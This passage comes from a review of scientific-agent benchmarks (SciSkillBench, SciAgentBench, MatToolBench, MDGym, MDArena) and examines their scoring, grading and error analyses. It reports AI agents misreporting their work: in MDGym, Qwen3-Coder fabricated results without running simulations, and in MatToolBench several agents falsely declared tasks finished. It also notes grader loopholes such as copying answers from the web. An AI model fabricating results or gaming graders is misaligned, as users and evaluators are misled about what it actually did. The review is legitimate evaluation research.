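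The reduced versions of DeepSolver help explain where the gains come from. GPT-5 scored 62.6% when it could search the web but not debug, and 85.4% when it could debug and inspect packages but not search. Evidently it could find most of what it needed by running code and inspecting the installed software. Qwen3-Coder did better with search alone (54.1%) than with debugging alone (30.1%). Huang and colleagues suggest that models like this are weaker at coding and debugging but reasonably good at searching. GPT-4.1 did best without search tools. It rarely used them when it had them, and the developers think the additional tools and instructions may have hindered it.

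Scores on the suite were already close to the maximum in 2025. Given three attempts, GPT-5 in CASCADE solved 114 of the 116 tasks, and the two it missed were at Level 1. Three models solved every Level 0 task within two attempts. A stronger model could hardly do better on this suite, except by solving tasks more consistently or with less help from the scaffold.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of SciSkillBench with newer models. In *FrontierPhysics*, You, Ke and colleagues (2026), three of whom helped develop CASCADE, cite SciSkillBench among benchmarks of individual tasks from scientific workflows. They say models quickly saturate such benchmarks because many of the tasks have fixed answers. FrontierPhysics instead gives agents whole physics research projects, and no configuration passed more than 46 of its 168 runs.

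### Difficulty measured by who solves a task

The two levels are a measure of difficulty that the developers set in advance. They also calculated a second one from the results. For each of the 58 problems in its Level 1 wording,

P = configurations that solved it / 28,

where a configuration solves a problem if at least one of its three attempts is correct. Problems with P of at least 0.5 count as simple and the rest as difficult, which gives 37 simple problems and 21 difficult ones.

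The labels depend heavily on which systems took part. Nine of the 28 configurations were models writing a single program from memory, and several of the models were small. A problem solved by all nine CASCADE configurations, Claude Code and three of the search-and-debugging configurations would have a P of 13/28, or 0.46, and would still count as difficult. GPT-5 in CASCADE solved 56 of the 58 problems, so it solved at least 19 of the 21 difficult ones.

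The labels don't follow the difficulty of the science either. In one problem labelled simple, the agent has to calculate the energy with which a nitrogen atom binds to a copper surface. It has to build the surface, place the atom and relax the structure, but it can do all of this in ASE, a Python library for atomic simulations, using a rough energy formula included in the library. In one problem labelled difficult, the agent has to calculate the charge on the nitrogen atom in hydrogen cyanide, a molecule of three atoms. This is a routine DFT calculation, but it runs in ORCA, a separate program. The agent has to write an input file in ORCA's own format and find the right charge in the output, which probably explains much of the difference in labels.

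Sorting problems by difficulty still reveals weaknesses that an average hides. Qwen3-Coder solved none of the difficult problems with search and debugging, but nearly half of them in CASCADE. Claude Code did well on the simple problems and much worse on the difficult ones. The developers define the labels from the same results they then break down by label, but each configuration contributes only 1/28 of a problem's P, so this circularity has little effect on any single system. A bigger limitation is that the labels go out of date as models improve, whereas the two wordings stay the same.

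### What the accuracy figures leave out

The grader checks only the final answer, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent with web search could copy a value from a documentation page instead of computing it. During the tests, the software blocked CASCADE's access to the folder that held the tasks and results. The developers have since put the benchmark online, so an agent tested today could find the benchmark's answers through a web search unless the tester prevents it.

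The accuracy figures also exclude runs that ended in malformed output, such as text that the grading program could not parse. The paper describes these as a small number of workflow failures, which is fair for GPT-5 in CASCADE. Its percentages correspond to 318 correct runs out of 341, which leaves out 7 of the 348 runs. Counting those 7 as failures lowers the score from 93.3% to 91.4%. Claude Code's 82.5% is 287 out of all 348 runs.

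For Qwen3-Coder the exclusions are much larger. Its published percentages with search and debugging are consistent only with 92 correct runs out of 270, which means that 78 runs, more than a fifth of the total, are missing from the calculation. Counting them as failures lowers its score from 34.1% to 26.4%. The same correction lowers its score in CASCADE from 64.4% to 54.0%. CASCADE keeps its lead, but the lower figures are the better guide to performance in practice, because a run with unreadable output gives the user no answer.

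The people who built the agent also wrote the tasks. Xu Huang, who designed and developed CASCADE, wrote all of them except those that use xTB, ASE and ORCA, which Junwu Chen contributed. Some task categories closely match CASCADE's strengths. It can read example code from the web, which helps with packages too new for a model's training data, and inspect installed software, which helps when the documentation is out of date. The paper does not mention a separate set of problems for developing the agent, so its prompts may suit these tasks better than tasks written by someone else. Such an advantage would most affect the comparison with Claude Code. It would matter less for the difference between the two levels of instruction, since the same agents received both wordings.

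### Right answers that change

SciSkillBench lets agents query live databases and install packages as they work. Researchers use the same tools this way, but it means stored answers can go out of date, as happened in ChemToolBench.

Database updates could make the stored answer to the sodium oxide problem outdated, because its phase diagram depends on all the relevant compounds in the Materials Project. Suppose, with invented figures, that the stored answer is −120.0000 kJ/mol and the database then adds a more stable crystal form of the same product, which lowers the reaction's ΔG by 5 kJ/mol. The worked solution would now return −125.0000 kJ/mol, and unless the tolerance is very wide, the grader would fail an agent that did everything right. A new compound with a different composition could also change the formula in the answer.

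A wider tolerance does not help when the answer is a set of labels. One problem asks for the Materials Project identifiers of the compounds that a particular form of LiMnO₂ would decompose into. A single new database entry could replace one of these identifiers.

Updates to software and datasets can also change the correct answers. In another problem, the agent must use pymatgen to convert the first structure in OBELiX, a dataset of lithium-conducting solids, into an ordered crystal, then give the symmetry group of the first result in a ranked list. A new release of the dataset could put another structure first, and a new version of the software could rank the results differently. The answer to the Ti₃AlC₂ problem is the difference between CHGNet's prediction and the database's value, so an update to either one changes it.

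A task's difficulty can change even if its answer stays the same. For example, problems with misleading documentation become easier once someone corrects it. Live services can also stop responding. The developers dropped several tasks because of practical problems such as "Too Many Requests" errors when agents tried to download the data.

This casts little doubt on the 2025 comparisons, as long as the runs took place close together. It matters more for anyone who tests a new model against the original answers, because changes in a database could make some of the model's correct answers look wrong.

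One remedy is to freeze the data, as in the silicon task, where the agent worked from a saved copy of the entry. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a newer set of research problems in materials science and biology, does this and marks every run by fixed rules against versioned inputs. Freezing everything would make SciSkillBench less realistic, however, since coping with new packages and outdated documentation is part of what it tests. Alternatively, because each SciSkillBench record includes a worked solution, a tester could run that solution on the same day as the agent and compare the two results. This would keep the answers current until an update broke the stored code too, which someone would then have to repair.

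## SciAgentBench and MatToolBench: long chains of calls and work in graphical programs

SciSkillBench's two levels differ in how much their instructions reveal, while SciAgentBench groups its tasks by length, from three steps or fewer to eight or more, to test whether agents that can complete a short calculation can also complete a long one. MatToolBench covers materials research software. In about half of its tasks, the agent must operate a program's windows and menus with a mouse and keyboard instead of calling functions.

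### SciAgentGym and its 1,780 tools

SciAgentBench runs inside an environment that Shen, Yang and colleagues describe in *SciAgentGym* (February 2026, revised May 2026). The environment has 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences, built on packages such as RDKit, ASE and pymatgen. Agents can also run Python code and query databases.

Every tool is a function that declares the types of its arguments and result. A type can be a number, a matrix or a SMILES string, which represents a molecule as a line of text. A tool that needs a more complicated object, such as a pymatgen crystal structure, takes a text description and builds the object itself. Each tool returns a value with details such as units and whether the calculation converged, or an error message if the call fails.

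Of the 1,780 tools, the agent sees only those relevant to its task during a test (five in one published materials example). The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent uses a short list of suitable tools, not how well it finds the right tool in a large library. The tools also vary in quality, since the developers set the pass mark for their automated tests at 75%.

### Selecting questions that strong models fail

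The developers made the 259 tasks in four stages:

1. They gathered about 5,000 candidates from existing question sets, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.
2. They gave each candidate to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and discarded it if the four averaged more than 50% correct.
3. They worked through the remaining tasks in SciAgentGym and kept those for which the tools gave a complete solution.
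4. Experts checked that each task needed several steps of reasoning.

The second stage lowers scores because it removes the questions that models find easy. Suppose the four models answer 75 out of 100 questions perfectly and average 20% on the other 25, for an overall average of 80%. After the filter removes the 75 easy questions, the same models average 20%. A low score on SciAgentBench therefore partly reflects how the developers chose the questions, and it is weak evidence of the share of ordinary scientific problems that a model can solve.

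The filter also puts GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at a slight disadvantage, because they helped select the questions they were tested on and other models did not. Questions with wrong stored answers pass the filter easily, because good models fail them, so catching these errors depends largely on human review. Shen and colleagues had reviewers check every item in full at least once and recompute the tool outputs.

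### Steps, success and path length

Level 1 has 54 tasks of up to three steps, Level 2 has 126 tasks of four to seven, and Level 3 has 79 tasks of eight or more. The tasks contain 1,134 sub-questions in total, or about four each, and an agent solves a task only if it gets all of them right. With *S*ᵢ equal to 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, the success rate over *N* tasks is

SR = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ.

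A second measure, success weighted by path length, reduces the credit for long solutions:

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ / max(*P*ᵢ, *L*ᵢ),

where *L*ᵢ is the number of steps in the experts' reference solution and *P*ᵢ is the number the agent took. Here is an invented example with four tasks:

| Task | Reference steps | Agent's steps | Solved | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | Yes | 3/3 = 1 |
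| B | 4 | 10 | Yes | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| C | 8 | 2 | Yes | 8/8 = 1 |
| D | 8 | 12 | No | 0 |

The success rate is 3/4, or 75%, and the SPL is (1 + 0.4 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.60. Task C gets full credit but no bonus, although the agent took only a quarter as many steps as the reference solution.

SPL comes from research on navigation, where a map can show the shortest route. Nothing comparable shows the shortest solution to a scientific problem. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their reference is just one of the valid solutions, and it can be longer than necessary. In one published example, white light falls on a film 350 nanometres thick with a refractive index of 1.4, and the agent must find which visible wavelengths the film reflects most strongly. Twice the thickness times the index is 980 nanometres, and dividing by 1.5 and 2.5 gives the answers, 653 and 392 nanometres. The expert's solution includes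 this arithmetic, then calls one tool to repeat it, another to confirm the result numerically and a third to plot it. An agent could therefore make two unnecessary calls here without losing credit.

SPL is still less strict than ChemToolBench's matching of tool calls, because the agent's steps don't have to match the expert's. It can also rank models differently from the success rate. GPT-5 solved more tasks than o3, but o3 had the highest SPL, 0.26 compared with 0.24 for GPT-5.

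The grader compares structured answers with stored answers, using a numerical tolerance of 0.05. If only text fields fail to match, GPT-4.1 judges whether they mean the same thing. One published example suggests that wrong answers sometimes pass. In it, a steel frame can carry 189.6 kilonewtons when the force acts in the given direction and 68.9 when it is reversed. A small model trained by the developers gave 68.9 for the given direction and 194.89 for the reverse, and the grader marked these answers correct.

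### What the models scored

The table shows success rates in per cent from the May 2026 revision. Every column after the first is for models with tools. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't indicate how well the best current agents perform.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 58.8 | 38.4 | 34.6 | 28.6 |
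| Grok-4.1 | 30.4 | 40.3 | 50.0 | 43.9 | 28.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 35.9 | 57.4 | 36.5 | 20.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8 | 32.6 | 54.2 | 33.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| o3 | 26.6 | 32.0 | 47.9 | 31.4 | 23.1 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 23.0 | 23.9 | 57.1 | 22.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Average of all 19 models | 23.3 | 28.3 | 47.4 | 28.0 | 16.4 | 19.0 |

Tools raised GPT-5's score by 9 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 13.5, but made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode (28.9% without tools and 28.8% with them). The task selection favours tools, because each task had to be hard for models without tools and solvable with them. The gain would probably be smaller on the original 5,000 questions, many of which the models may already have answered correctly without tools.

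Models scored lowest on average in materials science, but the subject has only 37 tasks. GPT-5's percentages are consistent with 10 correct out of 35 with tools and 9 out of 36 without, leaving out tasks on which it returned no response. That would mean it solved one more task with tools. Grok-4.1 and o3, which led the subject, were only about two tasks ahead. In chemistry, which has 81 tasks, GPT-5 scored 35.0% without tools and 43.8% with them.

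One of the materials tasks shows how little a tool may contribute. The agent sees a mass spectrum, a chart of the masses of a compound's fragments, and has to say how many chlorine atoms the compound contains. About a quarter of chlorine atoms are two mass units heavier than the rest, so one chlorine atom produces a second peak about a third as high as the main one, and two produce a second peak about 65% as high. GPT-5 read a ratio of 0.33 from the picture and made one call, to a tool that converts the ratio into a number of atoms. Gemini 2.5 Pro got a ratio of 0.65 and wrongly answered two. It probably misread the picture, since the peak-extraction tool needs the peak positions as input. About 65% of the tasks in the benchmark include images, so many failures may have little to do with tools.

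### Do errors simply compound?

Scores fall with length for almost every model, and the simplest explanation is that each extra step is another chance to fail. If every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Treating Level 1 as three steps, GPT-5's score of 58.8% gives

*p* = 0.588^(1/3) ≈ 0.838,

or about 84% per step. Over eight steps that gives 0.838⁸ ≈ 24%. GPT-5 actually solved 34.6% of Level 3.

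| Model | Level 1 | Level 3, predicted | Level 3, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.8 | 24 | 34.6 |
| Grok-4.1 | 50.0 | 16 | 28.6 |
| o3 | 47.9 | 14 | 23.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.4 | 23 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2 | 20 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 57.1 | 22 | 4.6 |
| Average of all 19 models | 47.4 | 14 | 16.4 |

Twelve of the 19 models did better on Level 3 than the calculation predicts, and seven did worse. The predictions tend to be too high because some Level 1 tasks take fewer than three steps and some Level 3 tasks take more than eight. If Level 1 tasks averaged two steps, the prediction for GPT-5 would drop to 12%.

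GPT-5's results thus give no sign that it fails on long tasks more often than an accumulation of errors would predict, and only weak evidence that it fails less often. Its Level 3 score corresponds to 27 of 78 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 45%, and the prediction is at least as uncertain. The abstract on the conference page for *SciAgentGym* also gives different figures for GPT-5, 60.6% falling to 30.9%. The prediction from those figures is 26%, less than 5 points below the observed score.

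Even a real gap would not show that GPT-5 is good at long chains, because several other things could produce it:

- **Tasks differ.** If a model could do every step of some tasks and none of others, its success rate would be the same at any length. Any mixture of easy and hard tasks pushes the long-task score above the prediction.
- **The filter changes the short tasks.** A three-step task on which strong models average 50% or less must contain at least one hard step. A ten-step task can be just as hard with easier steps, so Level 1 gives too low a value of *p* for Level 3.
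- **Agents recover.** A failed call doesn't ruin the task if the agent notices and corrects it.
- **Agents skip steps.** GPT-5 made an average of 3.41 tool calls per task. Given the number of tasks at each level, the reference solutions must average at least 4.6 steps. GPT-5 evidently did some of the steps in its head or left them out, so a task labelled as eight steps may have given it far fewer chances to fail.

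Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, by contrast, is the clearest case of a model doing worse than the calculation predicts. It nearly matched GPT-5 on Level 1 but solved only 4.6% of Level 3, a fifth of the predicted rate. Long tasks caused this model problems that the calculation doesn't account for.

### Repeated calls and ignored errors

Some of that trouble is visible in the trajectories. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, made 16.55 calls per task and solved 23.4%. Models that made more calls tended to succeed slightly less often (a correlation of −0.18). In the mass spectrum task, GLM-4.6V ran the same peak extraction about thirty times with identical results, then sent calls with no arguments until it reached the limit of 50 rounds. In a mechanics problem, another small model kept recomputing the same two stresses from round 7 to round 50.

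Shen and colleagues analysed what agents did after 6,617 errors. The median model changed its next action after 32.9% of errors, so it usually repeated the call that had just failed. Retrying the same tool with different arguments worked 6.6% of the time, and switching to another tool or approach worked 15.3% of the time. Most of the models in this analysis are weaker than GPT-5.

The low success rate of corrected calls may partly reflect faults in the software, although repeating an identical call is a mistake whatever caused the error. In the thin-film problem, Claude Sonnet 4's first call failed because the environment could not convert the tool's output to text. Changing the arguments probably would not have fixed this. Claude switched to a second tool, got the wavelengths and answered correctly, despite two more errors from a plotting tool.

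Training can reduce the problem. The developers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 11,074 trajectories, including some in which a call fails and the next one corrects it. Its success rate rose from 23.4% to 30.1%, and it made fewer calls. Training without the failed calls raised the success rate only to 26.6%.

### MatToolBench: working from screenshots

Agents in SciAgentGym receive error messages, even if they ignore them, but many programs in materials laboratories show their state only on the screen. Wu, Xie and colleagues published *MatToolBench* in September 2026 to test agents on such programs. Its 204 tasks run on a virtual Windows 11 computer with the real software installed.

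| Part | Tasks | Software | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical programs | 100 | JADE (X-ray diffraction), Avantage (X-ray photoelectron spectra), DigitalMicrograph (electron microscope images), VESTA (crystal structures), Materials Studio (molecular modelling) | Mouse and keyboard, guided by screenshots |
| Plotting | 16 | OriginPro | Screenshots, plus Python scripts run inside the program |
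| Code | 80 | Materials Project, OQMD, OPTIMADE, pymatgen | Python scripts with text output |
| Mixed | 8 | Combinations of the above | Files passed from one stage to the next |

In a graphical task, the agent receives a screenshot and writes a short command, for example to click, type, or move the pointer to a position given as a fraction of the screen's width and height. Three seconds later it gets a new screenshot. It has 50 steps to finish the task and declare it done.

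One of the hard tasks uses Avantage, a program for X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, which identifies elements and their bonding at a surface from the energies of electrons that X-rays knock out. The agent must open a carbon spectrum, copy it to a second window, add 3,333 to every intensity in the copy, arrange the two windows one above the other and save the result under a given name. The task carries seven points:

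1. The program has opened the right file.
2. Both windows contain the spectrum.
3. The agent has opened the "Add Constant" dialog for the second window.
4. The constant is 3333.
5. The changed spectrum appears in the second window.
6. The windows are arranged vertically.
7. The saved file exists.

An agent that does everything except arrange the windows scores 6/7, or 86%, in partial credit, but the task doesn't count as a success. The number of points in a graphical task also sets its difficulty level: one to three is easy, four is medium and five to seven is hard. Like the number of steps in SciAgentBench, this measures how much work a task takes, not how hard the science is.

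### Grading what is on the screen

The graders inspect the final state of the computer, so an agent is free to use menus, shortcuts or toolbar buttons. They use character recognition to read text in the screenshot, and look for coloured pixels that show which option is selected. For example, a grader checks that an agent has drawn an ellipse on a microscope image by looking for at least four green handles.

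To test the graders, Wu, Xie and colleagues took the final states from the 20 tasks in each graphical program and ran every task's grader on all of them. A grader should pass only the states that meet its own task's requirements. The graders' average F1 was 0.98. For DigitalMicrograph, the researchers excluded from this test several checks that could not distinguish between tasks, such as whether the letters "nm" appear on the screen, although the benchmark still uses those checks.

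Agreement on the state of the screen does not guarantee scientific correctness. For example, the grader for removing the background from a diffraction pattern checks whether the highest intensity falls by at least 20%. A correct subtraction could fail this test if the pattern had little background, and one that removed too much could pass.

The grading rules are looser outside the graphical part. An OriginPro task counts as a success if the agent has exported an image file to the right place, whatever the image shows. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rates the figure's quality separately. Results from OPTIMADE, a query format shared by many materials databases, vary between providers, so the grader accepts any valid query with valid saved output.

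### Scores, with and without hints

The table gives the results published in September 2026, in per cent. Partial credit is the share of points earned on graphical tasks, and the other columns give the share of tasks completed in full.

| Model | Graphical, partial credit | Graphical | OriginPro | Code | All 204 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.0 | 21.0 | 68.8 | 45.0 | 34.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.9 | 25.0 | 56.3 | 41.3 | 33.8 |
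| Kimi K2.5 | 46.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 36.2 | 27.5 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 52.1 | 24.0 | 12.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.1 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 17.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.1 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The top two models passed 70 and 69 of the 204 tasks. They did best on the parts with the most lenient grading. GPT-5.4 passed 85% of the OPTIMADE tasks, and without them its success rate on code tasks falls from 45% to 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls from 41% to 30% when the same tasks are excluded, which is only 5 points above its score on graphical tasks.

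Agents often stopped too early. When the four strongest models declared a graphical task finished, they were wrong 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. In two Avantage tasks, Doubao made mistakes that produced no error message. In one, it stopped after six steps with no data loaded, because it misread a tab highlighted by default as a sign of success. In the other, it kept clicking the wrong icon among several similar ones and opened 19 data tables.

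The scores in the table also come from prompts that include hints about each program, such as a warning to close JADE's startup dialog. That dialog accepts only reference patterns, so an agent that tries to open its sample data there gets stuck. Without the hints, Doubao's score fell from 25% to 5% on JADE and from 20% to 0% on DigitalMicrograph. Wu, Xie and colleagues see this as evidence that agents lack knowledge specific to each program.

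The JADE result supports that view, but the DigitalMicrograph result is less clear. The hint there is to close a floating panel that can cover the name of the open file, which the grader needs to read. An agent that opened the right file could fail because the panel was in the way. In a similarly doubtful case in JADE, Doubao fitted a diffraction pattern correctly but failed to print the report to a PDF because the virtual computer had no printer installed. The developers classify this as a gap in the agent's knowledge, but it is at least as much a fault of the environment.

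Agents score much higher on general tests of computer use. The developers cite 63.5% for an agent using GPT-5 on Windows Agent Arena, a set of everyday Windows tasks with the same 50-step limit. They caution that the agents, tasks and graders all differ, so the comparison suggests that scientific programs are harder for agents but doesn't show how much harder.

### Graphical programs compared with typed functions

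With a typed function, adding 3,333 to a spectrum in Avantage would take one call with two arguments, the spectrum and the number. The agent could learn from the function's name and description that the operation exists and from the types what inputs it needs, and a failed call would normally return a message. In the program's window, the agent has to find the command, make sure it applies to the right copy of the spectrum, enter the number and judge from a picture whether anything happened. Most of the seven points concern these tasks rather than the arithmetic, which is trivial.

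The two suites therefore reveal different weaknesses, and an agent could do well on one and badly on the other. SciAgentBench finds and operates the software for the agent, which leaves it mostly with the scientific work of choosing quantities, reading figures and combining results. Many of MatToolBench's graphical tasks specify the exact operation, such as rotating a copper crystal by 90 degrees, and test whether the agent can carry it out. Which suite is more relevant to a laboratory depends largely on whether its instruments' software can be controlled by scripts or only through a graphical interface.

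Neither suite measures how much the interface itself lowers an agent's score. MatToolBench's code tasks and graphical tasks involve different work, so the gap between their scores reflects both the interface and the difficulty of the tasks. Separating the two would require offering the same operations in both forms, as Shi, Pang and Li did for households and shopping sites. Adding a constant to a spectrum, rotating a crystal and subtracting a background would be suitable, since each is easy to offer both as a function and as a menu command.

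## Molecular dynamics benchmarks: simulations that run to the end and give wrong results

In SciAgentGym a failed call returns an error message, and the programs in MatToolBench at least show their state on the screen. A molecular dynamics program also stops for a misspelt command or a missing file, but it doesn't check whether the simulation suits the question, so a badly chosen simulation can run to the end and produce a believable but wrong number. Three suites from 2026 test agents on molecular dynamics. MDGym compares single quantities with stored values, MDArena checks the files that a workflow produces, and in ElectrolyteMD-Bench experts audit a whole study.

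### The stages of a simulation

A typical simulation has five stages:

1. Setup: the user places atoms in a box and chooses a force field, the set of formulas and constants that gives the forces between them.
2. Minimisation: the program shifts the atoms to lower their energy, which removes overlaps that would otherwise fling them apart.
3. Equilibration: the simulation runs at the target temperature and pressure until quantities such as the density stop drifting.
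4. Production: the simulation continues, and the program records the motion.
5. Analysis: the user turns the record into the quantity of interest.

The user also chooses an ensemble, which determines which quantities stay constant during the run. NVE, NVT and NPT all fix the number of atoms. NVE also fixes the volume and energy, NVT fixes the volume and temperature, and NPT fixes the pressure and temperature.

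Suppose an agent has to find the density of water at room temperature and 1 bar. It puts 1,000 molecules in a cube with edges of 3.2 nanometres and runs the simulation in the NVT ensemble. The volume is constant, so the density stays at its starting value:

density = (1,000 × 18.015 u) / (3.2 nm)³ ≈ 0.913 g/cm³.

The temperature is right, the energy is steady and the program ends normally. In the NPT ensemble, the box would have shrunk until the density was close to the real value of 1.00 g/cm³. The only sign of the error is the average pressure, which is strongly negative because the liquid is stretched, but the program prints it without a warning. With a starting edge of 3.15 nanometres, the same mistake gives a density of 0.957 g/cm³, which would pass a test with a tolerance of 5%.

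*MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes how the other choices can go wrong in the same way. Developers fit a force field to one class of materials and one range of conditions, but the program accepts it for any material and any conditions. The time step has to be short compared with the fastest vibration. In water, the oxygen-hydrogen bond vibrates about once every 9.5 femtoseconds, so the step can be at most about 1 femtosecond unless the simulation keeps these bonds rigid. A step that is far too long makes the energy grow uncontrollably, but a simulation whose step is only slightly too long may run to the end and sample the wrong arrangements of atoms.

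Analysis can also produce a wrong result from a sound simulation. To find the temperature at which a polymer turns glassy on cooling, the user fits two straight lines to a plot of density against temperature and takes the temperature where they cross. The result depends on the temperature ranges chosen for the fits.

### MDGym: problems, levels and reference values

Kumar and colleagues published MDGym in May 2026. Its 169 problems ask for 303 values. Each problem uses either LAMMPS, a general program popular in materials science, or GROMACS, which is used mainly in biomolecular research. The team took 68 LAMMPS input files and 14 GROMACS files from the programs' repositories, and most of the others from tutorials. Two came from research papers, and the team wrote some GROMACS files from scratch. They altered every file they had taken, for example by changing the material, the ensemble or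 the way a sample is stretched, so that an agent can't pass by running a published example unchanged.

Difficulty depends on how much work it takes to get from the program's standard output to the answer:

| Level | What the quantity needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Little processing of the normal output | Temperature, pressure, total energy per particle |
| Medium | Substantial processing | Coordination number, size of a coiled polymer chain, hydrogen bonds |
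| Hard | A special simulation, several stages or curve fitting | Stiffness, viscosity, diffusion coefficient, thermal conductivity |

These levels barely reflect how hard it is to obtain a valid simulation. The density of a polymer melt counts as easy under this rule because the program prints it, even though long chains untangle slowly and the simulation may need a very long equilibration before the printed density is reliable.

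The team ran every simulation themselves and stored the results as reference values. An agent writes its values to a file, and a deterministic grader accepts each one within 5% of the reference. A problem counts as solved only if every value passes.

Five experts then checked a sample of the references by each simulating ten systems from the supplied structure files and topology files, which list the atoms, bonds and force-field constants. Of their 95 values, 87 fell within 5% of the reference. Most references are therefore reproducible from the instructions, which matters because the benchmark's answers come from its developers' own runs. The eight mismatches affect at most eight of the 50 systems, so the experts matched every reference value to within 5% for at least 42 systems (84%). Errors in the references can't explain most of the agents' failures.

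The check is weaker evidence that the values are physically correct. The experts started from the same files and description as the developers, so an unsuitable force field would have given both groups the same wrong answer. The check also can't show whether the experts or the developers were wrong in the eight mismatches. Some may involve no mistake, since two short runs with different random starting velocities can differ by more than 5% in a noisy quantity.

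A tolerance of 5% can be too loose as well. One published problem asks for the average potential energy per particle of polyethylene over an NVE run of 1,000 steps, or half a picosecond. That energy is roughly 4 electronvolts per atom below the energy of separate atoms, so a 5% tolerance allows an error of about 0.2 electronvolts. Thermal motion at 300 K adds only about 0.04 electronvolts. An agent could probably pass by reporting the energy of the starting structure without running any dynamics.

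The average temperature, which is required in 87 of the problems, can be even easier. In an NVT or NPT simulation, the agent sets the temperature itself, so it can give the answer without running the simulation. The team therefore checked by hand whether agents had guessed, and failed any answer that didn't come from a simulation.

### Scores under a time limit

Kumar and colleagues tested four combinations of agent program and model between 25 April and 5 May 2026. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each agent reached each point.

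| Agent and model | Easy: ran a simulation | Easy: gave an answer | Easy: correct | Medium: correct | Hard: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84 | 33 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 98 | 37 | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 23 | 58 | 2 | About 0 | About 0 |
| OpenHands, gpt-oss-20b | 47 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the agents lack physical understanding. The results on hard tasks fit this conclusion much better than the results on easy ones. On hard tasks, Claude Code and Codex answered about a quarter of the time, and only about one answer in six was correct. On easy tasks, they gave no answer about two thirds of the time, but more than half of the answers they did give were correct.

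The time limit probably accounts for some of the missing answers. Each agent had

300 seconds + 3 × the running time of the reference simulation,

after which the software stopped it and marked the problem as failed. For the polyethylene problem this came to 3,450 seconds, which means that the reference run took 1,050. An agent that needs a few minutes to plan and then makes two mistakes late in the run may not have time for another attempt. If the reference takes only one minute, the agent has eight minutes for everything, including reading the task and writing the scripts. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may penalise agents that reason for longer before they act, and they didn't test how much the scores depend on it.

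### Crashes, invented numbers and abandoned tasks

Silent errors are the reason for building a benchmark like MDGym, but most of the errors the team classified came with a message. Syntax errors made up 37% of the errors in Claude Code's failed runs and 50% in Codex's. A model judge, GPT-5.4, also sorted the error messages from the simulation programs. In LAMMPS, about three quarters of them concerned the input script. In GROMACS, the largest group (29%) were mismatches between the atoms listed in the coordinate and topology files. The judge worked from error logs, so it couldn't find mistakes that leave no trace there. The wrong answers in the table are a better guide to those mistakes. On hard tasks, Claude Code and Codex submitted a wrong answer about 20% of the time, although some of these answers may have followed a visible error.

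Of the visible failures, unstable systems have the most to do with physics. LAMMPS reports "lost atoms" when an atom moves so far that the program loses track of it, often because two atoms started so close together that the force between them was enormous. Lost atoms accounted for 13.6% of the LAMMPS errors. In GROMACS, Codex got 55 runs through initialisation but only 15 to production, and Claude Code's count fell from 70 to 33.

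Qwen3-Coder's main problem was fabrication, which made up 46% of the errors in its failed runs. It gave an answer on 58% of the easy tasks but ran a simulation on only 23%, so on at least 35% it reported numbers without having simulated anything. The rule for detecting fabrication is somewhat broad. It counts an answer as fabricated if the working folder contains no simulation output or if the simulation log contains error lines, so it could wrongly flag an agent that fixed an early error and then completed the run.

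The smallest model, gpt-oss-20b, started a simulation on nearly half of the easy tasks, but then often stopped at an error message with time remaining and no answer. Stopping early like this made up 82% of its errors.

Missing commands caused 16% of the errors in Codex's failed runs. Kumar and colleagues consider this low and conclude that the environment was not a barrier. But the prompt told agents to assume that everything was installed and start right away, so the test setup may have caused some of these failures.

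### MDArena: workflows from biomolecular projects

In MDGym, agents receive the starting structures and report a few numbers. Mouroug Anand, Hsu and colleagues released MDArena in August 2026. Its 50 tasks come from real biomolecular research projects and put more weight on preparing the system and processing the results. *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MDArena showed agents can carry out individual operations and produce results but still fail the task, because they leave out an essential step or don't verify enough.

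MDArena's graders check the files that the agent leaves in its workspace. Crucible Bench (Liu et al.) reuses 20 MDArena tasks and gives partial credit on these checks. In November 2026, the best of its 14 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, earned 64.8% of the credit on these tasks, and the worst, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, earned 12.7%. The 64.8% includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that DeepSeek completed that share of the workflows.

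### ElectrolyteMD-Bench: one study of three electrolytes

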